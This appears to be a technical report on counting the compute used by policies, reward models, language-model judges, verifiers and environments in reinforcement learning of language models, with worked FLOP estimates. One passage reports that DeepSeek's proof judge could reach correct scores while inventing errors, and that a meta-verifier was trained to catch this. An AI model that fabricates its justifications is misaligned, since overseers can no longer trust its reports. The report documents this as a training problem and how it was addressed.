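# Counting the compute of reward models, judges, verifiers and environments in reinforcement learning training

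## How a reinforcement learning step runs and how its compute is counted

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Unlike pretraining, which uses existing text, reinforcement learning creates much of its material during training, because the model produces the attempts and other software runs the tasks and marks the results. All of this uses computing power, and published totals often leave part of it out.

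The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it, under a stated rule about what counts. Legislators use training compute to set thresholds, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how companies should measure it for the EU's AI Act. Researchers also use it to compare models, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that it has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. The chip time used to calculate FLOP can also be used to calculate the cost in dollars.

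### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In each step, the policy (the model being trained) generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 512 rollouts (complete attempts at a task). Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

The policy generates a rollout one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token requires a pass through the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These passes run on accelerators, chips built for neural-network arithmetic, such as GPUs.

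For a maths question, the rollout is just text. If the policy can use tools, the rollout alternates between the policy's actions and the replies of an environment, which is the software the policy acts on, such as a code repository or a browser. Most environments run on ordinary processors (CPUs), often inside a sandbox, which is an isolated container or small virtual machine. In *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), a framework for training tool-using models, a tool call can stall for seconds while the GPU has nothing to do for that rollout, so the framework runs many rollouts at once and lets some generate while others wait. CPU capacity and ordinary memory limit the startup of the environments.

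Next, a grader turns each finished rollout into a numerical reward. Some graders are verifiers, which are programs that check a response by rule and run on CPUs. Comparing a maths answer with a reference answer takes almost no compute. Running submitted code takes more, and *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes CPU workers scoring finished rollouts while the GPUs continue generating others. DeepSeek did much the same because its rule-based checks needed no GPU memory but took a long time. Other graders are neural networks. They include reward models, which output a score for a response, and judges, which are language models that write out a verdict. Both normally need accelerators.

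The learner, the part of the system that changes the policy's parameters, then takes the scored rollouts. DeepSeek used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which subtracts the average reward for a question from the reward of each answer to it, then divides by the standard deviation. The resulting "advantage" sets how strongly the update pushes towards or away from that answer. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that if all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and all the compute used to generate the group gives no training signal.

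Given the advantages, the learner does three pieces of work on accelerators, according to *CTRL* (2026). It computes the probabilities that a reference policy would have given to the same tokens, runs the policy forwards and backwards over the rollouts, and updates the parameters. The reference policy is a frozen earlier copy of the policy that keeps training from drifting too far; DeepSeek refreshed it every 400 steps. The system then copies the new parameters to the chips that generate rollouts, and the next step begins. Many systems overlap these phases and let the learner train on rollouts from a slightly older policy, which shortens the wall-clock time of a step without removing any of its operations.

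How long each phase takes depends heavily on the task. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports step times for an 8-billion-parameter model learning to fix bugs in real code repositories, using 32 H800 GPUs. An average step lasted 366 seconds, of which generation took 54%, the learner 23% and starting up environments 15%. When environments timed out, the average rose to 513 seconds. Gholipour and colleagues measured rollouts at 49% to 58% of step time on their own workloads and cite earlier measurements of 70% to over 90%. Shares of FLOP are quite different from these shares of time.

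### Estimating from the architecture

Anyone who knows a model's size and how many tokens it processed can work out the operations directly. In a typical layer each parameter multiplies one input, and the layer adds the product to a running sum, so a forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, needs two calculations per layer: one for the layer's parameters and one for its inputs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts each at roughly the cost of the forward pass, which adds 4 FLOP and brings the total to 6. With P parameters and D training tokens:

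C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission applies this to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and gets about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Some models, including DeepSeek's, are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. The blog guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) notes that P should then be the number of active parameters, which is 37 billion out of 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1-Zero. The formula omits the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text, so it undercounts the compute for very long sequences. By convention, it also excludes activations that a developer recomputes only to save memory. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats approximations that shift the total by less than 5% as acceptable.

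For reinforcement learning the bigger problem is that 6PD describes the learner alone. The rollouts came from somewhere, and generating them took a forward pass as well. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains an example small enough to follow by hand. The run had 50 steps, each with 128 questions and 8 rollouts per question, and the average response was 4,200 tokens long. That makes 215 million tokens. The paper's figures imply a model of 7 billion parameters, so:

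- generation: 2 × 7 billion × 215 million ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
- learner: 6 × 7 billion × 215 million ≈ 9.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The total is 1.2 × 10¹⁹, and a bare 6PD would have missed a quarter of it.

Published counts differ in what else they include. *BREAD* (2025) counts 6 FLOP per parameter per token for ordinary GRPO, with no separate term for generation. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts 8 by including the reference policy and omitting generation. It also gives 14 for PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes both generation and the reference policy, for a total of 10.

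| Count | Generation | Reference policy | Learner's forward and backward pass | Critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BREAD*, GRPO | – | – | 6 | – | 6 |
| *SFT-then-RL* | 2 | – | 6 | – | 8 |
| *Neural Thickets*, GRPO | – | 2 | 6 | – | 8 |
| *Neural Thickets*, PPO | – | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Shen and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 6 | – | 10 |

The number 8 appears in two of these rows but means something different in each. None of the rows includes compute for the grader or the environment. This hardly matters for Shen and colleagues' chess puzzles, because checking a move against the known solution takes very little compute. But for a run with a large judge, the same formula would leave out the judge's accelerator compute.

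D also needs a definition, because *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts prompt and generated tokens together, while *SFT-then-RL* counts only the response. The choice makes little difference with short maths prompts, but it can matter a great deal with tools, because the policy has to process the whole history of the rollout at every turn. If a rollout has 30 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens, the learner processes 30,000 tokens once. The generating chips also process 30,000 if they keep their earlier results in memory. If they recompute the history at every turn, they process 465,000, and generation takes about five times as much compute as the learner's forward and backward pass. Real systems fall between the two, depending on how much they cache.

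### Estimating from the hardware

The other standard method needs no knowledge of the model. It multiplies the number of chips N, the time L in seconds, the peak speed H of each chip in FLOP per second, and the utilisation U, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reached:

C = N × L × H × U

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 365 million GPU-seconds. Gao and colleagues list the H800's peak at 989.5 trillion FLOP per second. At that rate, the run would have performed 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Utilisation is uncertain, but Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed training runs, which would put R1-Zero between 1.1 and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

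The architecture-based method shows that that range is probably too high for this run. DeepSeek capped responses at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that. If every response had reached its cap, the policy would have generated about 211 billion tokens. Each rollout went through the learner once, so Shen and colleagues' 10 FLOP per token for each of the 37 billion active parameters gives 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 22% of peak. Actual responses must have been shorter on average, which lowers the figure. The estimate also omits attention compute, which would raise it and could be substantial at these lengths, so the check is rough. Still, a utilisation figure from pretraining seems to be a poor fit for reinforcement learning.

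By the formula, the learner's forward and backward pass takes three times the FLOP of generation, yet in Gao and colleagues' run generation lasted more than twice as long as the learner's work. Re-reading long histories may account for some of the gap. Some also arises because memory speed limits token-by-token generation, leaving much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Epoch AI prefers counting operations where the details are available, because hardware estimates usually rest on an assumed utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum also calls the formula more precise, though it also accepts hardware estimates.

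### The ledger

Putting the pieces of a step together gives a sum with four terms in FLOP, and one entry that stays apart:

accelerator compute = generation + grading + environment work on accelerators + learner updates

processor work = verifiers, sandboxes and environments, in vCPU-hours

A vCPU-hour is one hour of one virtual processor core, whether or not the core is busy. It has its own line because peak FLOP per second is a poor indicator of what a processor does when it runs a test suite.

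| Term | How to count it | Inside 6PD? |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2 × P × tokens the policy processes | No |
| Grading by reward models and judges | 2 × the grader's parameters × tokens the grader processes | No |
| Environment work on accelerators, such as a language model that plays a user | Depends on the software | No |
| Learner: forward and backward pass | 6 × P × rollout tokens | Yes |
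| Learner: reference policy and critic | 2PD for the reference policy; 6PD for a critic of the policy's size | No |
| Processor work | Cores reserved × hours | No |

So 6PD covers one item in the count, and only when D includes the rollout tokens. If D counts only pretraining tokens, the total includes no reinforcement learning compute. The formula also leaves out smaller items. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) excludes overheads such as optimizer updates, communication between chips and data loading because they are common to all the methods it compares.

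The hardware formula counts all work run on the chips in N, whichever of these lines it belongs to, so it automatically includes a reward model that shares GPUs with the policy. Gao and colleagues' system sends reward computation to separate on-demand servers, so the total would omit that work unless those servers' chips were also counted. R1-Zero's grading term in FLOP is zero because its graders were all rule-based programs. Its processor line is blank because DeepSeek's cost table lists only H800 GPU-hours and omits the processor time spent checking 5.3 million answers.

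## Reward models that output a single score

A program can check a maths answer, but not whether a summary is helpful or a reply is polite. To reward qualities like these, developers often train a neural network to predict which responses people would prefer, and use its output as the reward. The simplest version is a reward model that outputs one number per response. Graders that write out their reasoning before they score need more compute. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) describes scoring with such graders as a third stage that needs substantial GPU resources.

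### Learning from comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the reward model used to train InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. OpenAI then took a language model with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that outputs a single number, the reward r.

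Training pushes the reward of a preferred response above the reward of a rejected one. If the contractor preferred response w to response l, the loss for that pair is:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the model gives the contractor's choice a 50% chance, and if the contractor's choice has a reward 2 higher, the chance is 88%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the common way to train reward models that output a number.

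Nine ranked responses give 36 pairs. Processing every pair separately would run each response through the network eight times. OpenAI ran each response through once and computed the loss for all 36 pairs from the nine scores, which saved compute and stopped the model from overfitting.

### The reward model's share of a step

Once reinforcement learning starts, the reward model's parameters normally stay fixed. Scoring is a single forward pass over the prompt and the response, as *ReaL* (2024), a training system for this kind of reinforcement learning, defines it. With P for the policy's parameters and Q for the reward model's, scoring adds 2Q per response token to the 2P for generation and the 6P for the learner's forward and backward pass. The reward model's share is therefore:

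2Q / (8P + 2Q) = Q / (4P + Q)

If the reward model and the policy are the same size, the reward model's share of the compute is 2/10, or 20%. If the reward model has 6 billion parameters and the policy has 175 billion, as in the largest InstructGPT model, the share is 6/706, or 0.8%.

This leaves out prompt tokens. The learner and the reward model both process the prompt again for each response, while the generating chips can process it once and reuse the result for the whole group of responses. With very long prompts and short answers, an equal-size reward model's share rises from 20% towards 25%.

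PPO's extra networks reduce the reward model's share of compute. *RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists six model runs in a PPO step: the policy generates; the reward model, the reference model and the critic each make a forward pass; then the policy and the critic are each trained. The critic estimates, at every token, how much reward is still to come. If all the networks are the same size, the reference model adds 2P and the critic's training adds 6P, which brings the total to 18P and the reward model's share down to 2/18, or about 11%. Counting the critic's separate forward pass makes the total 20P and the share 10%.

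The critic is often the same size as the reward model, because developers can start it from a copy of the reward model, as OpenAI did. The reference model is the same size as the policy. The six runs then use 10P + 10Q of compute per token, and the reward model and critic together account for Q / (P + Q) of the total.

| Example | Policy (billions of parameters) | Reward model | Reward model's share, no critic or reference model | Reward model's share, full PPO | Reward model and critic together, full PPO |
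|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, largest | 175 | 6 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Equal sizes | any | same | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| InstructGPT, smallest | 1.3 | 6 | 54% | 16% | 82% |
| Pairing in *HybridFlow* | 7 | 70 | 71% | 18% | 91% |

OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three sizes of InstructGPT. When no critic is counted, that model takes most of the compute for the smallest policy but very little for the largest. The last row comes from *HybridFlow* (2024), which describes a training framework and mentions 7-billion-parameter policies with 70-billion-parameter reward models and critics. In that case 6PD, which covers only the learner's pass over the policy, is about 5% of the step's compute.

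GRPO has no critic, and *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent reasoning and agent systems train without one. Omitting the critic saves a lot of compute but raises the reward model's share of the rest. With equal-sized models for generation, the learner, the reference and the reward, that share is 2/12, or 17%.

### Why scoring takes less time than its FLOP suggest

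Li and colleagues timed each part of PPO on a 4-billion-parameter policy with a critic of the same size, using eight A100 GPUs. A typical step took 582 seconds, including 181 for generation and 160 for updating the policy. The critic's forward pass took 38 seconds and its update took 151, which together made up about a third of the step.

The critic's forward pass is a good stand-in for a reward model of the same size, because both process a finished response and output numbers instead of text. By the formula, it uses as many FLOP as generation, but it took about a fifth of the time because the chip can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel, whereas generation produces them one at a time. Adding a reward model to this run would have increased the FLOP by a ninth and the time by perhaps 7%.

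Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026), in *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, also describe scoring as small compared with generation. They tested two reward models on a laptop, both much smaller than a modern policy. Their main model typically took 19 to 63 milliseconds per response on the GPU, depending on the software, and 336 to 629 milliseconds on the CPU.

To process several responses together, software often pads the shorter ones with blank tokens until all have the same length. In their batching tests, padding to a fixed length cut the number of responses scored per second by a factor of 3.5 to 4 on the GPU and 5 to 8 on the CPU. The chip performs operations on the blank tokens too, so 2Q per response token can undercount the work several times over. Grouping responses of similar length eliminated the slowdown on the GPU.

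### Scoring steps, ensembles and shared networks

Some reward models score every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. This need not take more compute if the model processes the whole solution once, since Li and colleagues obtain a value at every token from one forward pass. Compute rises when software calls the model separately after each step and reprocesses the solution from the start. With 20 steps of equal length, the model processes 10.5 times as many tokens, and the equal-size share rises from 20% to 72%. Caching earlier results brings the compute back down. Search takes even more compute, because the policy tries many alternative steps and the reward model has to score each one. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that moderate compute per call can then become a major bottleneck.

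Ensembles average the scores of several reward models to reduce the effect of any one model's errors. The developer has to train separate networks, because running one fixed network several times gives essentially the same score each time. The compute to run k of them is 2kQ per token. Five reward models of the policy's size would take 5/9 (56%) of the step's compute, while five the size of InstructGPT's reward model would take 4% beside its 175-billion-parameter policy. If the ensemble consists of several output layers on one shared network, the compute stays close to that of a single model.

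The policy and the critic can also share a network. Besta and colleagues describe a variant with two output layers, one for the next token and one for the expected reward, which removes most of the critic's separate compute. Li and colleagues freeze a trained critic and also use it as the reward model. The score comes from a forward pass that PPO already makes, so the reward adds no FLOP, and freezing the critic removes its update. Step time fell from 582 to 421 seconds, and a 300-step run used 281 GPU-hours instead of 388. But training that critic first took 939 GPU-hours of ordinary PPO. That training also produced the starting policy, so only part of its compute counts toward the critic. If all of it did, it would take about nine runs to save as many GPU-hours as the training used.

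### InstructGPT's published compute

Ouyang and colleagues give compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter model on human-written examples took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60. The paper does not specify whether the 60 includes the reward model's compute, but its appendix has enough detail to work out how much difference that could make.

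Reinforcement learning ran for 256,000 rollouts. Prompts averaged 166 tokens and OpenAI capped responses at about 1,000, so the policy processed at most about 300 million tokens. Generation, the learner and the reference model together use 10 FLOP per parameter per token, which comes to 5.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 6 petaflop/s-days. For every rollout, OpenAI also mixed eight examples of ordinary pretraining text into the updates, to stop the model from getting worse at standard language tasks. If each example filled the model's 2,000-token input limit, this text amounted to 4.1 billion tokens and took 50 petaflop/s-days.

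The two add up to 56, close to the published 60. So most of the published figure is probably pretraining text, and the reinforcement learning itself is at most a tenth of it.

Over the same 300 million tokens, the reward model would have used 0.04 petaflop/s-days and the critic 0.17, so counting the reward model would not change the rounded figure of 60. The reward model was kept small partly to limit compute. Ouyang and colleagues write that a 175-billion-parameter reward model and critic would have greatly increased the compute of PPO. By the count above, models of that size would have added another 6 petaflop/s-days, doubling the reinforcement learning part. Larger reward models were also less stable in training, and in early experiments the 6-billion-parameter ones led to equally strong policies.

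### Reward models in recent runs

InstructGPT's tiny share is a poor guide to later runs, because some of them pair small policies with large reward models. Song and colleagues trained reward models from a 32-billion-parameter base and used them in reinforcement learning on a policy that had 7 billion parameters in their main experiments. Eight MI300X GPUs trained the policy, and another eight only ran the reward model. The reward model that outputs a single score took 133 seconds per step, and the whole run took 38 hours.

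Song and colleagues do not give the length of a full step, but their other runs allow a rough estimate. Slower graders lengthened the run to 47 and 108 hours. If slower grading explains all the extra time, the run had roughly 400 to 600 steps, and the 133 seconds would be 40% to 60% of each step. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the formula gives a FLOP share of 32/(28 + 32), or 53%. The agreement is partly coincidence, since the reward model had its own GPUs and FLOP shares do not normally match time shares.

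Over the 38 hours, the policy's GPUs and the reward model's GPUs each used 304 GPU-hours, so an estimate that counted only the GPUs training the policy would miss half the total. The reward model's GPUs were probably idle for much of the time. *HybridFlow* describes the same trade-off for critics, where putting the policy and the critic on separate GPUs lets them train in parallel but leaves those GPUs idle for a third of the time.

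Many other runs have no reward model. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the training report of a Cantonese language model with versions of 8 and 30 billion parameters, reward computation took 0.003 hours, or about 11 seconds, over the 150 steps of the first stage. That is far too short for a large network to have processed the responses, which fits the report's description of the reinforcement learning as using verifiable rewards. The forward passes that compute token probabilities took much longer, 16% of the time for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one.

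Song and colleagues' research experiment on 16 GPUs shows that a reward model can take half the accelerators in a run, but developers of the largest models may well choose quite different proportions.

### The one-off compute of training a reward model

These shares cover only the compute used to run a reward model. Developers train the reward model once, before or between reinforcement learning runs, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude that training from a model's total compute.

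The compute used to train InstructGPT's reward model can be estimated. OpenAI made one pass over 33,207 prompts, which averaged 199 tokens and had four to nine responses each. Ouyang and colleagues do not give the average length of the responses. If every prompt had nine responses of 1,000 tokens, the data would total 358 million tokens, counting the prompt with each response. At 6 FLOP per token for each of the model's 6 billion parameters, training would take 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.15 petaflop/s-days. With four responses of 100 tokens, it would take about a ninth of that. Even the high estimate is only 0.25% of the 60 petaflop/s-days used for reinforcement learning.

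Training the reward model still took more compute than running it. The contractors ranked between 133,000 and 299,000 responses, and the reward model scored 256,000 rollouts. Training takes three times as much compute per token as scoring, so it took 1.6 to 3.5 times as much compute in total if the responses and rollouts were equally long. OpenAI could spread the training compute over several runs because the same reward model served every policy.

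The total is much larger if it includes generating the responses that the contractors ranked and pretraining the reward model. If the 175-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses, generation took 350 billion FLOP per token, against 36 billion for training the reward model on that token. The reward model also started from a pretrained GPT-3 model of 6 billion parameters. If OpenAI pretrained that model on as much text as the largest GPT-3 model, its pretraining took about 125 petaflop/s-days, twice as much as the reinforcement learning. So the compute for one small reward model ranges from a few hundredths of a petaflop/s-day to more than 100, depending on how far back the count goes. The pretrained model had other uses, which is a good reason not to count all of its pretraining toward the reward model.

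Training Song and colleagues' reward model took 21 hours on eight GPUs, or 168 GPU-hours, and running it took another 304. The policy also used 304 GPU-hours, so the reward model accounts for 61% of the total of 776.

Reward models that score individual steps can take far more compute to prepare, because each step needs a label. One method, Monte Carlo labelling, has a language model finish the solution many times from each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer, so every completion adds generation compute. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists one project, Athena-PRM, that needed 10 hours on eight GPUs where a Monte Carlo baseline took 20 days. Another project in the survey reported 2,457 GPU-hours on A100s. In a third, training the reward model itself took only 28 GPU-hours.

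## Language models as judges

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. For example, a program can't verify that a proof in ordinary English has no gaps or that a research report covers its subject. The Chinese company Moonshot AI's announcement of its K2 model gives the research report as a typical task with no verifiable reward. Reward models can score such texts, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) points out that these models need many human comparisons and tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting.

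Developers therefore often prompt a language model to judge the response, and software converts the model's written verdict into a reward. Judges usually take more compute than reward models of the same size, because they generate text as well as process it and developers often call them many times for one response.

### How a call runs

A call to a judge starts with a prompt containing instructions, the original question, the response, and the standard to judge it by, which may be a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria). Rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset have 7.5 criteria on average. For example, the rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis has seven criteria, one of which requires the response to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours.

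How much the judge then writes depends on the developer. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge writes a single word for each criterion, True or False. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge is prompted to copy each criterion, give a reason in one or two sentences, and assign a credit of 0, 0.5 or 1. Judges of proofs write far more, because they have to go through the argument step by step.

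The developer can put the whole rubric into one call or make a separate call for each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues tried both while training a 7-billion-parameter policy with 16 responses per question. At 7.5 criteria, separate calls require 120 calls per question, while the whole-rubric version requires 16. The whole-rubric version also produced better policies overall. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the open-ended medical test, so part of the gain on that test may come from the policy learning that judge's preferences. But the policies trained with rubrics also improved on a multiple-choice science test, which does not have this problem.

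### The formula and a worked case

A judge with Q parameters uses about 2Q FLOP for every token it reads and every token it writes. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) applies the same rule to a single call. For k calls on one response:

judge compute = 2Q × k × (prompt + response + rubric + written tokens)

The rubric tokens are those the developer includes in each call, which may cover one criterion or all of them. Like P, Q counts only active parameters.

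Suppose the judge is as large as the policy, the prompt and response together have 4,000 tokens, and the rubric has ten criteria. The judge assesses each criterion in a separate call. Each call includes 500 tokens of rubric, and the judge writes 500 tokens.

- generation and the learner's forward and backward pass: 8P × 4,000 = 32,000P
- judge: 2P × 10 × (4,000 + 500 + 500) = 100,000P

The judge uses 100,000 of the step's 132,000 FLOP per policy parameter per rollout, or 76%. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, judging takes 7.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per rollout and everything else takes 2.2 × 10¹⁴. The formula 6PD would count 18% of the total. Adding the reference policy lowers the judge's share to 71%.

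Most of this compute goes into reading the same 4,000 tokens ten times. Prompt caching avoids the repetition. What a language model computes for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if several calls begin with the same text, the server can store the results for that text and reuse them. The judge then processes the shared tokens once:

cached judge compute = 2Q × [prompt + response + k × (rubric + written tokens)]

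In the worked case this is 2P × (4,000 + 10 × 1,000) = 28,000P, and the judge's share falls to 47%. But if each criterion comes before the response in the prompt, the ten calls differ from the start and the server can reuse almost nothing.

Caches can also be incomplete. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, describes storing results on disk for requests that share a beginning. One part of the model's attention produces results about eight times as large as the rest, and DeepSeek chooses how much of that to store. If it stores none, the server has to recompute 128 tokens at the end of the shared text for every layer in the model. The larger model has 61 layers, so that is about 7,800 tokens, and caching a shared text of 4,000 tokens would save nothing. This is DeepSeek's general serving system, and its judges may use a different setup.

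The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which combines two changes.

| Change to the worked case | Judge's share, no caching | Judge's share, shared tokens cached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 47% |
| Judge ten times the policy's size | 97% | 90% |
| Judge a tenth of the policy's size | 24% | 8% |
| Four votes on each criterion | 93% | 64% |
| 36 criteria | 92% | 71% |
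| Verdicts of one token | 74% | 36% |
| Prompt and response of 400 tokens | 90% | 87% |
| Prompt and response of 40,000 tokens | 72% | 24% |
| Rollout of 40,000 tokens, of which the judge reads 4,000 | 24% | 8% |
| The same rollout, and a judge a tenth of the policy's size | 3% | 0.9% |

For very short responses, caching makes little difference because the rubric and the judge's output make up most of the tokens. For very long responses, the rubric and verdicts add little compute, and the judge's share approaches that of a scoring reward model. For a judge of the policy's size, the limit is 20% if it reads the response once and 71% if it reads it ten times.

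Agents that search or use tools often have long rollouts and short final answers, so a judge that reads only the answer uses a small share of the compute. Some judges, however, need the whole history. *SeekJudge* (2026) concerns agents that operate a computer through screenshots, where the cost of judging depends on how many images the judge reads. It compares all judges at the same price per token and under the same cache rule, and the cost gap between its own judge and the more expensive ones widens as the number of images grows.

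The FLOP share also understates how long judging takes. In the worked case, the judge writes 5,000 tokens per response, more than the policy writes, and caching doesn't shorten this slow, token-by-token generation.

### Reducing the number of calls

Having many criteria can make research reports expensive to judge. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes training an agent to write such reports, and estimates that scoring one report against its full rubric with a large model would take dozens of inferences. The developers considered this too slow and expensive for large-scale training, so they used a strong model to score and explain a set of examples, then trained a dedicated judge on the results. They reasoned that the quality of the rubric often affects agreement with human experts more than the strength of the judge does.

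Gunjal and colleagues found a similar result. Policies trained with judges of different sizes scored between 0.250 and 0.279 on the medical test when the judge used a rubric, and between 0.220 and 0.254 when it gave a simple rating without one. The rubric helped most with the smallest judge, which has 7 billion parameters, and brought its policy's score close to those obtained with larger judges. If this holds more widely, many runs could use a judge much smaller than the policy. The evidence so far is from a 7-billion-parameter policy, though, and a small judge may miss errors in the work of a much stronger policy.

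Judging only some of the criteria also saves compute. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) borrows a method from educational testing, where some exam questions separate strong students from weak ones better than others. A small network predicts how difficult and informative each criterion is, and the system sends only the most useful ones to the judge. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained on half the criteria scored within 0.1 points of one trained on all of them. In the worked case, judging five criteria instead of ten would lower the judge's share of compute from 76% to 61% without caching, and from 47% to 36% with it.

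Writing the rubrics takes compute too, but only once per question. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) recommends using a strong model to write them and a judge that uses less compute during training, because judging is repeated at every training step. Preparing a rubric can still take many steps. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a language model revises the rubric for each question for up to ten rounds and compares pairs of responses to test the revisions.

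### Repeated votes and judges that check judges

A judge, unlike a reward model that outputs one number, can give different verdicts on the same response because language models choose each token partly at random. Developers often run the judge several times and combine the verdicts.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model, meaning a judge trained to write assessments and scores. The paper reports results for 32 votes. In a second, smaller check, a reward model reads each written assessment and estimates whether it is sound, and only the better half of the votes count. These results come from judging benchmarks, so they do not show that anyone used 32 votes throughout a training run.

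If all the votes use the same prompt, the server can cache everything except the tokens the judge writes. If the judge is the same size as the policy and each vote is one call on the worked case's 4,000 tokens, 32 votes would take 91% of the step's FLOP without caching and 56% with it. But DeepSeek-GRM can judge several responses together, and its developers shuffle the responses before each vote to avoid position bias. Shuffling changes the text near the start of the prompt, so most of the cache can't be reused.

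Votes can also come from different judges. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with five judges, and the resulting scores varied substantially. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. Their method did better than any single judge by giving more weight to confident judges and excluding rollouts on which the judges disagreed strongly. So a large increase in judging compute can bring no benefit if the developer combines the verdicts badly. The excluded rollouts still count in full toward the compute for generation and judging.

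The most elaborate documented design is DeepSeek's system for checking mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls it a verifier, but it counts as a judge here because it is a language model. It lists the problems it finds in each proof and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

DeepSeek trained this judge by reinforcement learning on proofs that mathematicians had scored, and rewarded it for scores close to theirs. But the judge could give a bad proof the right score while inventing errors. To prevent this, DeepSeek trained another judge, the meta-verifier, to read the first judge's analysis and assess whether the errors are real. The average quality score that the meta-verifier gave the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the first judge's proof scores.

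The policy that writes the proofs started as a copy of the judge, so the two were the same size. In each rollout, the policy writes a proof and then an assessment of it. The judge's score for the proof makes up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on whether the self-assessment predicted the judge's score and whether the errors it listed were real.

Each rollout therefore needs at least two assessments. If each assessment processes as many tokens as the rollout itself, two of them take 4/12, or 33%, of the step's FLOP by the usual count, and eight would take 67%. The actual share depends on how long the judge reasons. Shao and colleagues do not give the number of calls per proof in training or the compute for either part.

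Training the judge adds more compute. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model once, before reinforcement learning, whereas DeepSeek's judge goes through its own reinforcement learning in every round. During that training, the judge counts as the policy and the meta-verifier as its grader. In the last two rounds, the judges also replaced the mathematicians who labelled new proofs. The system generated n analyses of each proof, and m further checks on every analysis that reported a problem. This can take up to n × (1 + m) calls per proof, or 72 if both numbers are 8.

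DeepSeek used still more judging when it tested the finished model on its hardest competition problems. It began with 64 proofs per problem and generated 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 per problem before any revision. This compute was spent using the model, so it does not belong in the training total, but it shows how much judging a developer may do when an accurate verdict is valuable enough.

### Policies that judge themselves

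Several recent large models were trained with the policy as its own judge. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes this method for creative writing and open-ended questions. K2 generates several responses to a prompt, compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics, and ranks them. Training also updates K2's judging ability, using tasks whose answers a program can check.

Comparing responses in pairs quickly increases the compute. Eight responses make 28 pairs, and a judge that compares them all reads each response seven times. With long responses and no caching, judging would take 7/11, or 64%, of the step's FLOP. Sorting methods need fewer comparisons. The report does not give the number of responses, the number of comparisons or the compute for judging.

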